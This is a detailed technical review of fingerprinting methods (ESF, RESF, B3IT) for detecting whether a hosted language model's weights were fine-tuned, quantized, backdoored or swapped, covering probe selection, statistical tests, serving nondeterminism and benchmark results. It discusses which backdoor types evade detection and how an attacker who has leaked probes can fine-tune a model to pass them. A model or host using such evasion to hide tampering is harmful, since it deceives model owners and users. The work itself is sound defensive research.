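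Coverage is a crude measure because it counts a neuron as covered once any probe has activated it. Suppose one image gives two neurons activations of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Once the owner has picked either image, the other adds no coverage. But if someone changes the neurons' outgoing weights by 2 and −1, only the second image's output changes, by 3.

The rule also works poorly for language models. Many of them use smooth activation functions such as SwiGLU, whose neurons are rarely exactly zero, so almost any prompt would cover almost every neuron. An owner would have to pick a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

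### Spreading out the hidden states

ESF, which scores a prompt by the length of its last hidden state (the internal vector $r$), chooses probes by distance instead of coverage. Its Max Coverage Strategy picks the first probe at random from the pool, then repeatedly adds the probe whose hidden state is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The owner can give the trusted third party a table of the distances so users can request a set of any size. SDBF, a method for image classifiers by Bai and colleagues, includes a similar rule to spread probes along the decision boundary.

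Bai and colleagues tested the strategy on the copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with backdoors in the last three layers. A single probe detected 47.6% of these copies, two random probes detected 61.6%, and two probes chosen for distance detected 88.2%. Two probes would detect 72.5% if their detections were independent. A random second probe detected about a quarter of the copies that the first had missed, while one chosen for distance detected more than three quarters.

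Some of this advantage may come from the distant probe being stronger on its own. Searching for the farthest point tends to find outliers, which may be easier to disturb than typical members of the pool. Bai and colleagues do not report how well each selected probe works alone, which would separate the two explanations.

Comparing hidden states makes sense for detecting changes to the output layer. If tampering adds a matrix $\Delta_U$ to that layer's weights, the logits for a prompt with hidden state $r$ move by $\Delta_U r$. Two prompts therefore miss the same changes if their hidden states point in the same direction or in opposite directions, but the distance rule prefers opposite directions. If the first probe has $r = (1, 0)$, the rule ranks $(-1, 0)$, at a distance of 2, above $(0, 1)$, at a distance of 1.41, even though $(-1, 0)$ reveals nothing new and $(0, 1)$ reveals every change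 that the first probe misses. Exact opposites are probably rare among real hidden states, so the practical loss may be small.

The strategy's accompanying proof gives it little support. The proof assumes that the hidden states are independent random draws with mean zero, equal variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a bell curve's. But the optimiser has selected these prompts for hidden states with large norms, and the strategy then picks each one by its distance from the others. Equal variance is also doubtful, because the final normalisation gives the coordinates unequal gains.

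The proof also defines the joint sensitivity of a set as the highest single score in it, so no set can score higher than five copies of the best probe. According to the proposition, a random batch will probably contain a high-scoring probe and be well spread out. This result doesn't show that choosing distant probes improves detection.

Even the claim about the high score is wrong, because the proof reverses an inequality. It uses a standard result that very long random vectors are rare to conclude that at least one vector in the batch will probably be very long. For five normally distributed vectors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, at least one should exceed a certain length at least 95% of the time, according to the proposition. The standard result shows that this happens at most 2.5% of the time. Only the experiments, then, support the strategy.

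### Choosing by the determinant

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with how to choose measurements before any results are known. It evaluates a set of probes by the sum of their Fisher information matrices, $M = \sum_i F_i$. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) describes the standard ways of reducing such a matrix to a single number. T-optimality maximises the trace of $M$, and D-optimality maximises its determinant.

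The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so T-optimality gives the same set as taking the top few probes by score. If repeats are allowed, it sends the best prompt every time. The determinant is large only if the set provides information in every direction. For P, Q and R, with equal noise in each output, the two rules disagree:

| Pair | Trace of $M$ | Determinant of $M$ | Directions missed |
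|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 15.25 | 0 | 22% |
| P and R | 13 | 36 | 0% |
| Q and R | 10.25 | 25 | 0% |

In a language model, the determinant is zero for any affordable set. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry information about at most 149,999 independent directions, so five probes cover fewer than 750,000 out of 7 billion. For the same reason, no small set can guarantee detection of the worst possible change. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, as *Reviving The Classics* (2025) does when choosing which pairs of answers people should compare. For $k$ probes with one output each and equal noise,

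$$\det\left(\lambda I + \sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}\right) = \lambda^{d-k}\det\left(\lambda I_k + G\right), \qquad G_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive constant, $d$ is the number of weights and $I_k$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. The owner therefore needs only the dot products between gradients, which fit in a five-by-five table for five probes.

No published study appears to have used the determinant to choose tamper probes for a language model, though researchers have used it to choose training data. *FisherSFT* (2025) picks sentences for fine-tuning by starting from an identity matrix $V$ and repeatedly adding the sentence that most increases $\ln \det V$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to choose both the conversations and the people who judge them.

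The FisherSFT procedure would be easy to adapt to ESF's pool. Adding a prompt with hidden state $r$ raises $\ln\det V$ by $\ln(1 + r^{\top}V^{-1}r)$, and finding $r$ requires only a forward pass. The procedure also avoids the problem with opposite vectors. After a first probe at $(1, 0)$, the vector $(-1, 0)$ would add 0.41 to $\ln\det V$, compared with 0.69 for $(0, 1)$.

A black-box verifier should also consider which tokens compete in each answer. If "yes" and "no" are nearly tied on one prompt and "red" and "blue" on another, the two prompts are sensitive to changes in different rows of the output matrix, even if their hidden states are similar.

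The determinant measures how precisely a verifier could estimate the weight change from the replies, but the verifier only needs to know whether there was one. An owner with some idea of the likely changes could instead maximise the average probability of detecting them. This probability levels off near 100%, so another probe for a change that is already easy to detect adds almost nothing. Averaging the Fisher information over the likely changes would work less well, because each probe would again add its own score regardless of which others were chosen.

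The owner could make a few dozen altered copies of the model, record which probes detect which copies, and repeatedly add the probe that detects the most copies missed by those already chosen. This is the neuron-coverage procedure with altered copies in place of neurons. Testing the chosen set on copies made by a different method would show whether it works only for the changes used to select it.

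### How detection grows with the number of probes

Hu and colleagues draw one or five RESF probes at random from their pool of 100, rather than choosing probes that complement one another. On copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned with LoRA on clean data, one probe detected 37.9% of changes. If probes detected changes independently, five would detect 90.7%, but the paper reports 98.8%, about what nine independent probes would achieve.

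Detection with randomly drawn probes cannot exceed the formula's prediction by that much if the verifier raises an alarm whenever any probe does. For a single altered copy, randomly drawn probes raise alarms independently, so the formula is almost exact. Drawing without repeats from a pool of 100 raises the limit only slightly, to 91.3%. If some copies are easier to detect than others, the average over copies can only be lower, because extra probes add little on the easy copies.

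The random pairs in the ESF experiment reach 61.6%, below this limit of 72.5%. For random pairs, the shortfall equals the variance in the detection rate across copies, so the standard deviation is about 33 percentage points. We would expect such a wide spread if many of the probes had similar gradients, since a given copy would then trigger either most of them or very few.

RESF's false-positive rate on the same model also unexpectedly falls, from 1.52% with one probe to 0.54% with five. If one alarm were enough to flag a change, adding probes could not lower the rate, and with five independent probes it would rise to about 7.4%. Requiring two alarms out of five would cut the rate to 0.2%, but the detection rate would be only about 63%. A test that pooled the replies to all five prompts could improve both rates, because several weak deviations can add up to strong evidence. The algorithm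 in Hu and colleagues' Appendix D handles a single prompt, and the paper gives no rule for combining several.

ESF states that an alarm from any one probe is enough to flag a change. But when the host sampled more randomly than the owner had allowed for, the reported false-positive rate fell from 11.2% with one probe to 2.8% with five. Under the stated rule, the rate with five probes cannot be below 11.2%, because the first of the five is drawn at random from the pool and would alone raise a false alarm 11.2% of the time.

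The single-probe rates are therefore a safer basis for planning. At RESF's single-probe detection rate of 37.9%, an owner who treated an alarm from any probe as a detection would need ten independent probes to reach 99% detection, and would wrongly accuse an honest host about 14% of the time.

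## How does the verifier decide that the answers have changed?

An image classifier gives the same label each time it receives the same input, so the owner can record one label per probe and treat any other label as evidence of a change. With a language model that samples its tokens, this rule would raise a false alarm whenever the model sampled a less likely token. If the most likely answer to each probe has a probability of 95%, one query would produce a false alarm 5% of the time, and a set of five probes would produce at least one 23% of the time.

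The verifier has to judge how unlikely the replies would be if the model's weights had not changed. ESF, RESF and B3IT each use a different rule for this.

### ESF: a list of allowed tokens

For each probe, Bai and colleagues record the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to produce first. The verifier sends the probe, splits the reply into tokens with the model's tokenizer, and raises an alarm if the first token is not on the list.

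If the host samples only from the 50 likeliest tokens or fewer, an unaltered model cannot produce an unlisted token, apart from rounding errors around fiftieth place. Temperature makes no difference, because it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Bai and colleagues tried hosts that sampled from the top 10, 20 and 50 tokens and had no false positives. When the host sampled from the top 100, the unaltered model failed 11.2% of the time with one probe and 2.8% with five. (Under the stated rule the rate should rise with more probes, as the previous section explained.)

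A longer list would prevent these false alarms, but it would also hide more changes. The rule already misses any change that only moves probability between listed tokens. In the three-token model, for example, tampering cut the probability of "yes" from 0.67 to 0.58. All three tokens would be on the list, so the verifier could not detect this change with any number of queries.

The detection rates in this experiment are hard to reconcile with a list of fixed length. Looser sampling should make tampering easier to detect, since it produces more of the unlikely tokens that are missing from the list. But for backdoors in the last three layers, the single-probe detection rate fell from 98.2% when the host sampled from 10 tokens to 59.8% with 50 and 47.8% with 100. Using a shorter list when the host sampled from fewer tokens would explain the high rates in those settings, but Bai and colleagues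 say they kept the list at 50 tokens.

### RESF: unlisted tokens that come too early

Hu and colleagues send each probe up to 100 times and apply two tests to the replies. Beforehand, the owner lists every token with a probability above 1% at a temperature of 0.7 and records $p_{\text{out}}$, the total probability of the unlisted tokens.

An unaltered model will occasionally produce an unlisted token, so the first test counts one only if it appears early. The chance of getting through $n$ replies without one is $(1-p_{\text{out}})^n$. Setting this equal to $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the intended false-positive rate, and solving for $n$ gives the limit

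$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.001$, the ratio is 10.05, so an unlisted token in any of the first 11 replies triggers an alarm. An unaltered model triggers a false alarm with probability $1 - 0.999^{11}$, or 1.09%, slightly more than the intended 1%. Rounding down to 10 replies would keep the rate just below 1%. If tampering raised the share of unlisted tokens to 20%, this test would detect it 91% of the time, but only 43% of the time if the share rose to 5%.

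Rounding up does more harm when $p_{\text{out}}$ exceeds $\alpha$. The formula never gives a limit below one, so an unlisted token in the first reply always triggers an alarm. If six unlisted tokens each have a probability of 0.9%, an honest host fails 5.4% of the time. An owner can avoid this by discarding probes whose $p_{\text{out}}$ exceeds $\alpha$.

### RESF: fitting a temperature before testing

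If the host samples at a different temperature from the owner, the same weights produce tokens in different proportions. The second test allows for this by finding the temperature that best fits the replies, then checking whether the remaining differences are too large to be due to chance.

If the recorded probabilities are $p_i$, a new temperature turns them into

$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

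where $\beta$ is the recorded temperature divided by the host's. The verifier picks the $\beta$ that makes the replies most likely. This is the value at which the average of $\ln p_i$ over the replies matches the average that $q(\beta)$ predicts. Multiplying each $q_i(\beta)$ by the number of replies gives the expected counts $e_i$, and the verifier compares them with the observed counts $n_i$ using Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

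$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}.$$

Suppose the three-token model gives 100 replies. Its recorded probabilities predict about 67 "yes", 24 "maybe" and 9 "no".

| What happened | "yes" | "maybe" | "no" | $\chi^2$ without fitting | $\chi^2$ after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host halved the temperature | 87 | 12 | 1 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Tampering made "maybe" rarer than "no" | 87 | 3 | 10 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

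Both hosts would fail if the verifier did not fit a temperature. With the fit, the change of temperature explains the first row almost perfectly, but the second host still fails because no temperature can make "maybe" rarer than "no".

The threshold for an alarm depends on how many times the verifier runs the test. Hu and colleagues repeat it after every reply from the 30th to the 100th. To keep the overall false-positive rate below 5%, they divide 5% by the 71 tests, which raises the threshold in this example from 3.8 to 11.5.

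The fit also hides any tampering that acts like a change of temperature. In the two-token model, multiplying both weights by 1.1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.91, so by design this test does not detect it.

The test can also fail on the most stable probes. RESF searches for prompts that the original model answers almost the same way every time, and such a prompt may have only one token above the 1% cut-off. The test then has two categories, listed and unlisted. The total number of replies and the fitted temperature use up both degrees of freedom, so the test cannot detect a change. For these probes, detection depends entirely on the rule about early unlisted tokens.

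The fit covers only temperatures at or below the recorded one. At higher temperatures unlikely tokens become more common, and the false-positive rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B rose to 2.12% at a temperature of 1. Even at the recorded temperature, the best-fitting $\beta$ will fall below 1 by chance in about half of all tests, although Hu and colleagues assume in their solver that this never happens. If the software then uses $\beta = 1$, it has not fitted $\beta$, and the threshold is slightly too low.

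A larger error comes from rare tokens, for which the chi-squared approximation is inaccurate. For a probe with three listed tokens and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.001$, the expected number of unlisted tokens in 30 replies is 0.03, so a single one adds about 31 to $\chi^2$, well above the threshold of 14.5. By the published formulas, one unlisted token in the first 60 replies would trigger an alarm, even though the first test disregards it after the 11th reply. An unaltered model would fail this way 5.8% of the time. The measured rates for single probes were lower, between 0.24% and 1.52% across five models. One likely reason is that the sampler in these experiments discarded roughly the least likely 1% of the distribution, which removes many unlisted tokens.

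### B3IT: comparing the tokens that appear

B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues' method using near-tied prompts, works without recorded probabilities. The verifier samples each prompt 50 times at the start and a few times later, always at the lowest available temperature. Under the basic rule, the verifier raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of replies but not the other.

Suppose $k$ tokens are exactly tied. A particular one of them is missing from $n$ replies with probability $(1-1/k)^n$. Adding this up over all $k$ tokens and both sets, of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate:

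$$k\left(u^{n_1} + u^{n_2}\right), \qquad u = 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The test misses a change only if every reply, before and after, is a token that both versions of the model can produce. If such tokens make up a fraction $a$ of the original model's tied tokens and a fraction $b$ of the altered model's, the miss rate with $n_1$ samples before the change and $n_2$ after it is at most $a^{n_1}b^{n_2}$. When tampering breaks a two-way tie, the altered model produces only one of the two tokens, so $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. With 50 initial samples, the miss rate is then at most $2^{-50}$.

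Chauvin and colleagues also prove that, in this case, the false-positive rate and miss rate of any test with $n$ samples on each side add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. By the two formulas above, the two rates for their own test add up to at most ten times that bound.

False alarms are the main problem when the later set is small. With two tied tokens and three later samples, an unaltered model produces only one of the tokens 25% of the time. With five such prompts, at least one prompt would show only one token 76% of the time. To keep the false-positive rate below 1%, a verifier would need eight later samples for one prompt, or ten per prompt for five prompts.

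In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues average distances over several prompts because a single prompt can give the same distance whether or not the model has changed. For each of five prompts, they compute the total variation distance between the 50 initial samples and three later ones, then take the mean across prompts. If two replies are exactly tied and the initial record is accurate, the distance for an unaltered model is 0.5 when all three later replies agree and 0.17 when they don't, for an average of 0.25. If the tie has broken, the distance is always 0.5.

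Suppose a verifier raises an alarm when at least four of the five prompts each give three identical replies. This rule takes 15 queries and would wrongly accuse an honest host 1.6% of the time, assuming the original model splits exactly 50–50 between two replies to each prompt. If the split is 90–10, an unaltered model gives three identical replies to a prompt 73% of the time, so the owner should choose prompts whose initial samples are split almost evenly.

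### What else changes the replies

These error rates assume that replies are independent and that the model's probabilities stay fixed as long as its weights do. Commercial services often break both assumptions.

One cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation at zero temperature to this effect, because the order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes in one batch. An identical batch produces an identical result, but a customer can't see or control the other requests, so the result appears to vary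 at random.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different completions, all of which agreed on the first 102 tokens. Comparing whole replies would therefore raise many false alarms. Comparing only first tokens is much safer, unless the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

Hosts can remove this source of variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a change to SGLang, a program for serving language models. Caching of earlier requests also caused variation in SGLang. Even with such software, results can change when the model moves to a different processor or software version. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, so replies to a repeated probe may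 come from machines that round differently.

Faults in the serving software can have larger effects. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. It attributes the problems to infrastructure alone, yet each bug could have made a tamper check fail:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company balanced its load.
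- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai characters in an English reply. ESF's list and RESF's first test look for exactly this kind of token.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. This could change the answer to even the most stable probe.

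The routing error also shows why replies may not be independent. Anthropic says that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. A verifier who sent 100 queries in a row might therefore have tested a single misconfigured server 100 times, and the statistical tests would have counted the replies as 100 independent samples.

Editing the system prompt can also change the probabilities of the first token. In their paper on log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Chauvin and colleagues also found an endpoint where a text-only check would have raised an alarm because the text of the tokens changed, although the probabilities did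 not. The cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer.

Testing through an app adds further possible causes of a change in the answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints in 2026 to three changes affecting the company's coding and agent products, and found that the API was unaffected. The verifier should therefore send probes directly to the API wherever possible.

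### From a detected change to proof of tampering

An alarm is evidence that the service behaves differently from the reference, but a change to the weights is only one possible cause. Statistical significance does not help identify the cause, because with enough queries a hardware upgrade can produce as strong a result as a backdoor.

Even a real change to the weights may be authorised. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected on commercial endpoints matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. The verifier may never learn the cause of other changes. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

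False alarms also accumulate when a verifier tests often. A daily test with a 1% false-positive rate raises between three and four false alarms a year. If the host altered the weights once a year and the test always caught it, only about one alarm in five would be real. Repeating the test after each alarm would cut the false alarms due to random sampling to about one every 27 years. It would not prevent false alarms caused by a new processor or system prompt, because the repeated test would give the same result.

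An owner who still has the original model can investigate further by running it with different number formats, batch sizes and hardware, running quantized copies too, and calculating how likely the observed replies are under each version. If an 8-bit copy makes the replies far more likely than the original does on any hardware tried, the owner can strongly suspect quantization. The comparison covers only the explanations the owner thought to include, so something else, such as an unknown system prompt, could still be responsible.

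### Calibrating the test

The best way to set a threshold is to run the whole test on an unchanged model. For RESF, an owner can do part of this without a graphics card by drawing replies from the recorded probabilities and applying both tests to them, thousands of times. This measures the actual false-positive rate from sampling noise, including the effects of rounding, repeated checks and rare tokens. The owner can then raise the threshold until that rate is acceptable.

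Simulated draws leave out the effects of batching and hardware, so the owner next tests the unaltered model under realistic traffic. For each model, Chauvin and colleagues mixed 16 test prompts with 48 random ones in every batch. They compared the original with itself 1,000 times to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. An owner needs many runs, because 300 tests without a false alarm show only, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

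A private test can't reproduce everything about the host's system, so the owner should also collect replies from the endpoint itself soon after uploading the model. These replies show the normal variation on that service, but the owner still needs the answers recorded from the original to check that the hosted copy was genuine to begin with. Spreading the queries over different hours, and over several accounts if the host allows it, makes them less likely to all reach the same server or run under the same level of traffic.

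For long-term monitoring, the threshold should be based on each endpoint's own history. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Their hourly data added up to about 43 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 tests. Even if the noise had been normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms.

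The verifier can also wait to see whether a change lasts. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints with B3IT, they reported a change only if the mean distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out short-lived faults, but it delays the alarm and can miss a host that serves an altered model for only a few hours at a time.

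The threshold of 0.5 is also high. If the model originally answered a prompt with one token 60% of the time and another 40%, and now always gives the more common one, the distance is only 0.4. The average passes 0.5 only if, on enough prompts, the model settles on the less common token or produces new ones, so this rule would miss some broken ties however long they lasted.

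## How well do these probes detect real changes?

In the two published experiments on language models, sets of five probes detected at least 96% of the changes of each kind the researchers tried. Single probes detected between 32% and 100%. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### The models and the changes

Bai and colleagues tested ESF, and Hu and colleagues tested RESF, on almost the same five open models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B. The two papers may have used different versions of Mistral.

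Both teams made the same light changes to each model: fine-tuning for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, with and without a backdoor trigger in 10% of them, and quantization to 8 and 4 bits. They also replaced each model with each of the other four.

Bai and colleagues made ten altered copies for each kind of change, training on one example per step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Quantizing a model ten times should give ten identical copies, so each of their quantization results probably describes only one altered model. Hu and colleagues do not report their learning rate or how many copies they made.

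In the table, the one-probe columns show the average over the five models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The five-probe columns show the worst result for any model.

| Change | ESF, one probe | ESF, five probes | RESF, one probe | RESF, five probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 93% (72–100) | 100% | 81% (75–88) | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 70% (46–95) | 100% | 65% (50–73) | over 99.9% |
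| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 67% (56–80) | 99.8% | 42% (32–64) | 97.8% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 93% (76–100) | 100% | 83% (76–89) | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71% (48–96) | 99.6% | 68% (59–74) | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74% (63–87) | 99.8% | 42% (35–55) | 96.4% |
| 4-bit quantization | 70% (56–81) | 99.6% | 76% (62–86) | over 99.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 55% (43–66) | 99.2% | 60% (38–82) | 97.0% |
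| No change (false positives) | 0% or 11.2% | 0% or 2.8% | 0.8% (0.2–1.5) | 0.5% |

ESF's false-positive rates are only for the smallest Qwen model. The higher rates apply when the host samples from 100 tokens instead of 50 or fewer.

### Which changes are hardest to detect?

LoRA is the hardest change for RESF on all five models. For ESF, 8-bit quantization is hardest on three of them, last-layer fine-tuning on the smallest Qwen model, and LoRA on the smallest Llama. (One appendix table in the ESF paper swaps the rates for LoRA and last-layer tuning, but its other tables agree with the figures above.)

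Probes detect changes more often when more of each reply is checked. When Bai and colleagues checked three tokens instead of one, the average single-probe detection rate for backdoors in the last three layers rose from 71% to 84%.

If a host secretly replaces the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the half-billion version, one ESF probe detects the swap 74% of the time and one RESF probe 73%. If the substitute comes from a different model family, one ESF probe detects it at least 99.8% of the time and one RESF probe between 80% and 93%.

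ESF detects a fine-tuned copy of the larger Qwen model 98% of the time but detects the smaller Qwen model less often. This is surprising because the fine-tuned copy is presumably much closer to the original. Training on Alpaca may change how a model begins its replies, and ESF looks at the first token. Two models from the same family may respond to gibberish in similar ways, whereas a model that has just learned to answer instructions may start quite differently. If so, these experiments overstate how well the probes would detect fine-tuning that doesn't change how replies begin.

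Hu and colleagues also tested the smallest Qwen model early in its training on backdoor data. After 10 steps, one probe detected the change 37.65% of the time and five probes 98.8%. At one example per step, about a third of such runs would not yet have included an example with the trigger, so the probes were probably detecting the training and not a working backdoor. That is still useful to an owner who wants to know about any change. The five-probe figure is again higher than the 90.6% that independent probes would achieve if any one alarm counted as a detection.

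An attacker who knows the probes can train the model to keep answering them the same way. Bai and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated attacker half of their probe pool. As the attacker fine-tuned the last three layers of the smallest Qwen model, single-probe detection with the leaked half fell to zero, while detection with the other half fell only slightly. Because both halves came from the same generator, the result suggests that attackers would gain little by making their own probes with ESF. The owner must still keep some probes secret, and probably replace them after use.

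RESF's single-probe rates look less precise than their two decimal places suggest. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives eight detection rates for fine-tuning, backdoors and quantization, plus a false-positive rate. Eight of these nine figures are within 0.01 percentage points of a multiple of 1/66. For example, 37.88% is 25/66, 62.12% is 41/66, and the false-positive rate of 1.52% is 1/66. The paper describes 100 probes tested ten times each, which would give multiples of 0.1%. If there were only 66 tests, the margin of error on the 37.88% would be about 12 percentage points, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 8%.

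### Why the two methods cannot be ranked

RESF's single-probe rate is below ESF's in 25 of the 40 combinations of model and change. ESF does better on LoRA and full fine-tuning, and RESF does better on most of the quantized models. Hu and colleagues did not run ESF themselves, although several of them had worked on it. They compared RESF with unoptimised prompts and with two methods adapted from image classifiers. The two papers also measure different things:

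| | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per probe | 1 | up to 100 |
| Reason for an alarm | the first token is not among the original's 50 likeliest | an unlisted token comes too early, or no temperature explains the token counts |
| Probe pool | the best 500 of 2,500 | 100 |
| How the five are chosen | one at random, the rest by distance | all at random |
| Host's sampling settings | not stated for the main results | temperature 0.7, top 50 tokens |

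The number of replies matters most. Five ESF probes need five replies, while five RESF probes may need 500. Sending each ESF probe several times would raise its detection rate, because each extra reply gives the altered model another chance to produce an unlisted token. ESF's lead would therefore probably grow if both methods used the same number of replies. But the extra replies would also cause more false alarms if the host samples from more than 50 tokens.

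The number of probes also complicates the comparison. ESF spreads its five probes apart, which raised detection considerably in its own tests, and RESF does not. A fair comparison would use the same altered copies, number of replies and false-positive rate for both methods, but nobody appears to have published one.

### A benchmark with changes of every size

A detection rate for "fine-tuning" depends on how much fine-tuning there was. A method that detects 5,000 training steps may miss fifty. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure this, in the same study that introduced their log-probability method. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered copies of it, with changes that range from barely noticeable to drastic:

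- ordinary and LoRA fine-tuning, for between 1 and 512 steps with one conversation per step;
- pruning, which sets between a thousandth and all of the weights to zero, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones;
- random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation between about 0.00003 and 1.

The fine-tuning data are real conversations between people and GPT-4, chosen because current models already write in a similar way, which makes the training hard to detect. The learning rate is $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the one used to test ESF. The benchmark has no backdoors or quantized copies, so it tests a different set of changes from the ESF and RESF experiments.

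LoRA was the hardest change to detect here too, for every method tested. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of the smallest Qwen model about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. After 256 steps, ordinary fine-tuning had moved them about 250 times as far. They attribute the difference to LoRA's low rank. A LoRA correction can match only the largest components of a full update, so it has to be smaller.

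The limit on rank can explain only part of a gap this large. The best rank-8 approximation to a matrix of rank $R$ keeps at least $\sqrt{8/R}$ of its length. The matrices in this model have a rank of at most 896, so the limit could make the update at most about 11 times smaller. Chauvin and colleagues also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which accounts for some of the rest. Another likely cause is that LoRA normally starts with one of its two thin matrices set to zero, so the first few steps hardly change their product. This would also explain why the gap narrows as training continues. This pattern suggests that LoRA is hard to detect mainly because short runs change the weights so little, and that longer runs or higher learning rates would make it easier to detect.

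### What ROC AUC measures

TinyChange results are given as ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A change detector usually produces a number, such as the distance between two sets of replies, and raises an alarm if the number is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more changes but causes more false positives. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

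The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a higher number than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.90 means this happens nine times out of ten.

With an average AUC of 0.90, a verifier who can accept few false alarms may still miss many changes. If the scores for altered and unaltered models follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to detecting 57% of changes at a 5% false-positive rate, and only 30% at a 1% rate. The average can also hide differences between altered copies, since a method that separated four-fifths of them perfectly and did no better than guessing on the rest would also average 0.90.

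### B3IT on TinyChange

To test B3IT, the method that looks for nearly tied answers by repeated sampling, Chauvin and colleagues extended the benchmark to nine models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They also widened the range of changes to include pruning as little as one weight in a million and fine-tuning for up to 4,096 steps.

With five prompts and three replies to each, B3IT reached an average AUC of 0.90. After a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was still 0.87. Running this test every hour for a year would cost $2.20 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

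Among the other methods that use only a model's text output, Model Equality Testing (MET), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, performed best. It collects longer replies to a set of prompts and compares them position by position. MET scored 0.61 at about the same cost as B3IT. Its best score was 0.88, at $67 a year, which is 30 times the price. The algebra questions from MMLU were worse than both methods at detecting fine-tuning.

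The log-probability method performed slightly better than B3IT in the same comparison, and it cost only 14 cents a year in the earlier study. But when a verifier can't see log-probabilities, well-chosen prompts make up most of the difference in accuracy.

The benchmark does not include a move to different hardware among its harmless changes. Such a move can change which of several nearly tied answers a model gives, so B3IT's false-positive rate could be much higher on a service that changes its processors.

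Nobody appears to have run ESF or RESF on TinyChange. The B3IT paper describes ESF as limited to models whose weights are available, and leaves it out of the comparison. A rough conversion is possible, because a test that gives only a yes or no, with detection rate $a$ and false-positive rate $b$, has an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

This gives 0.68 for RESF with one probe and 0.99 with five, after ten steps of backdoor training. These figures are not directly comparable to B3IT's 0.87 after one step, because the training data differ, the learning rates may differ, and five RESF probes can take 500 queries compared with 15 for B3IT.

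### How much of the gain comes from the gradient?

A tamper check can improve through better probes or a better rule for judging the replies. Hu and colleagues' comparisons on backdoored copies of the smallest Qwen model help separate the two effects.

| Probes | Rule | All weights | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | RESF's tests | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Sensitive samples, adapted from images | likeliest token only | 15% | 13% | 12% |
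| RESF's | RESF's tests | 89% | 62% | 42% |

With RESF's tests held fixed, optimised probes detect three to four times as many changes as unoptimised ones. RESF optimises for both low entropy and a large gradient. In its ablation, the gradient accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement, averaged over the order in which the two objectives are added. That share can't be explained by the probes being gibberish alone, because probes optimised only for low entropy came from the same kind of search and did much worse.

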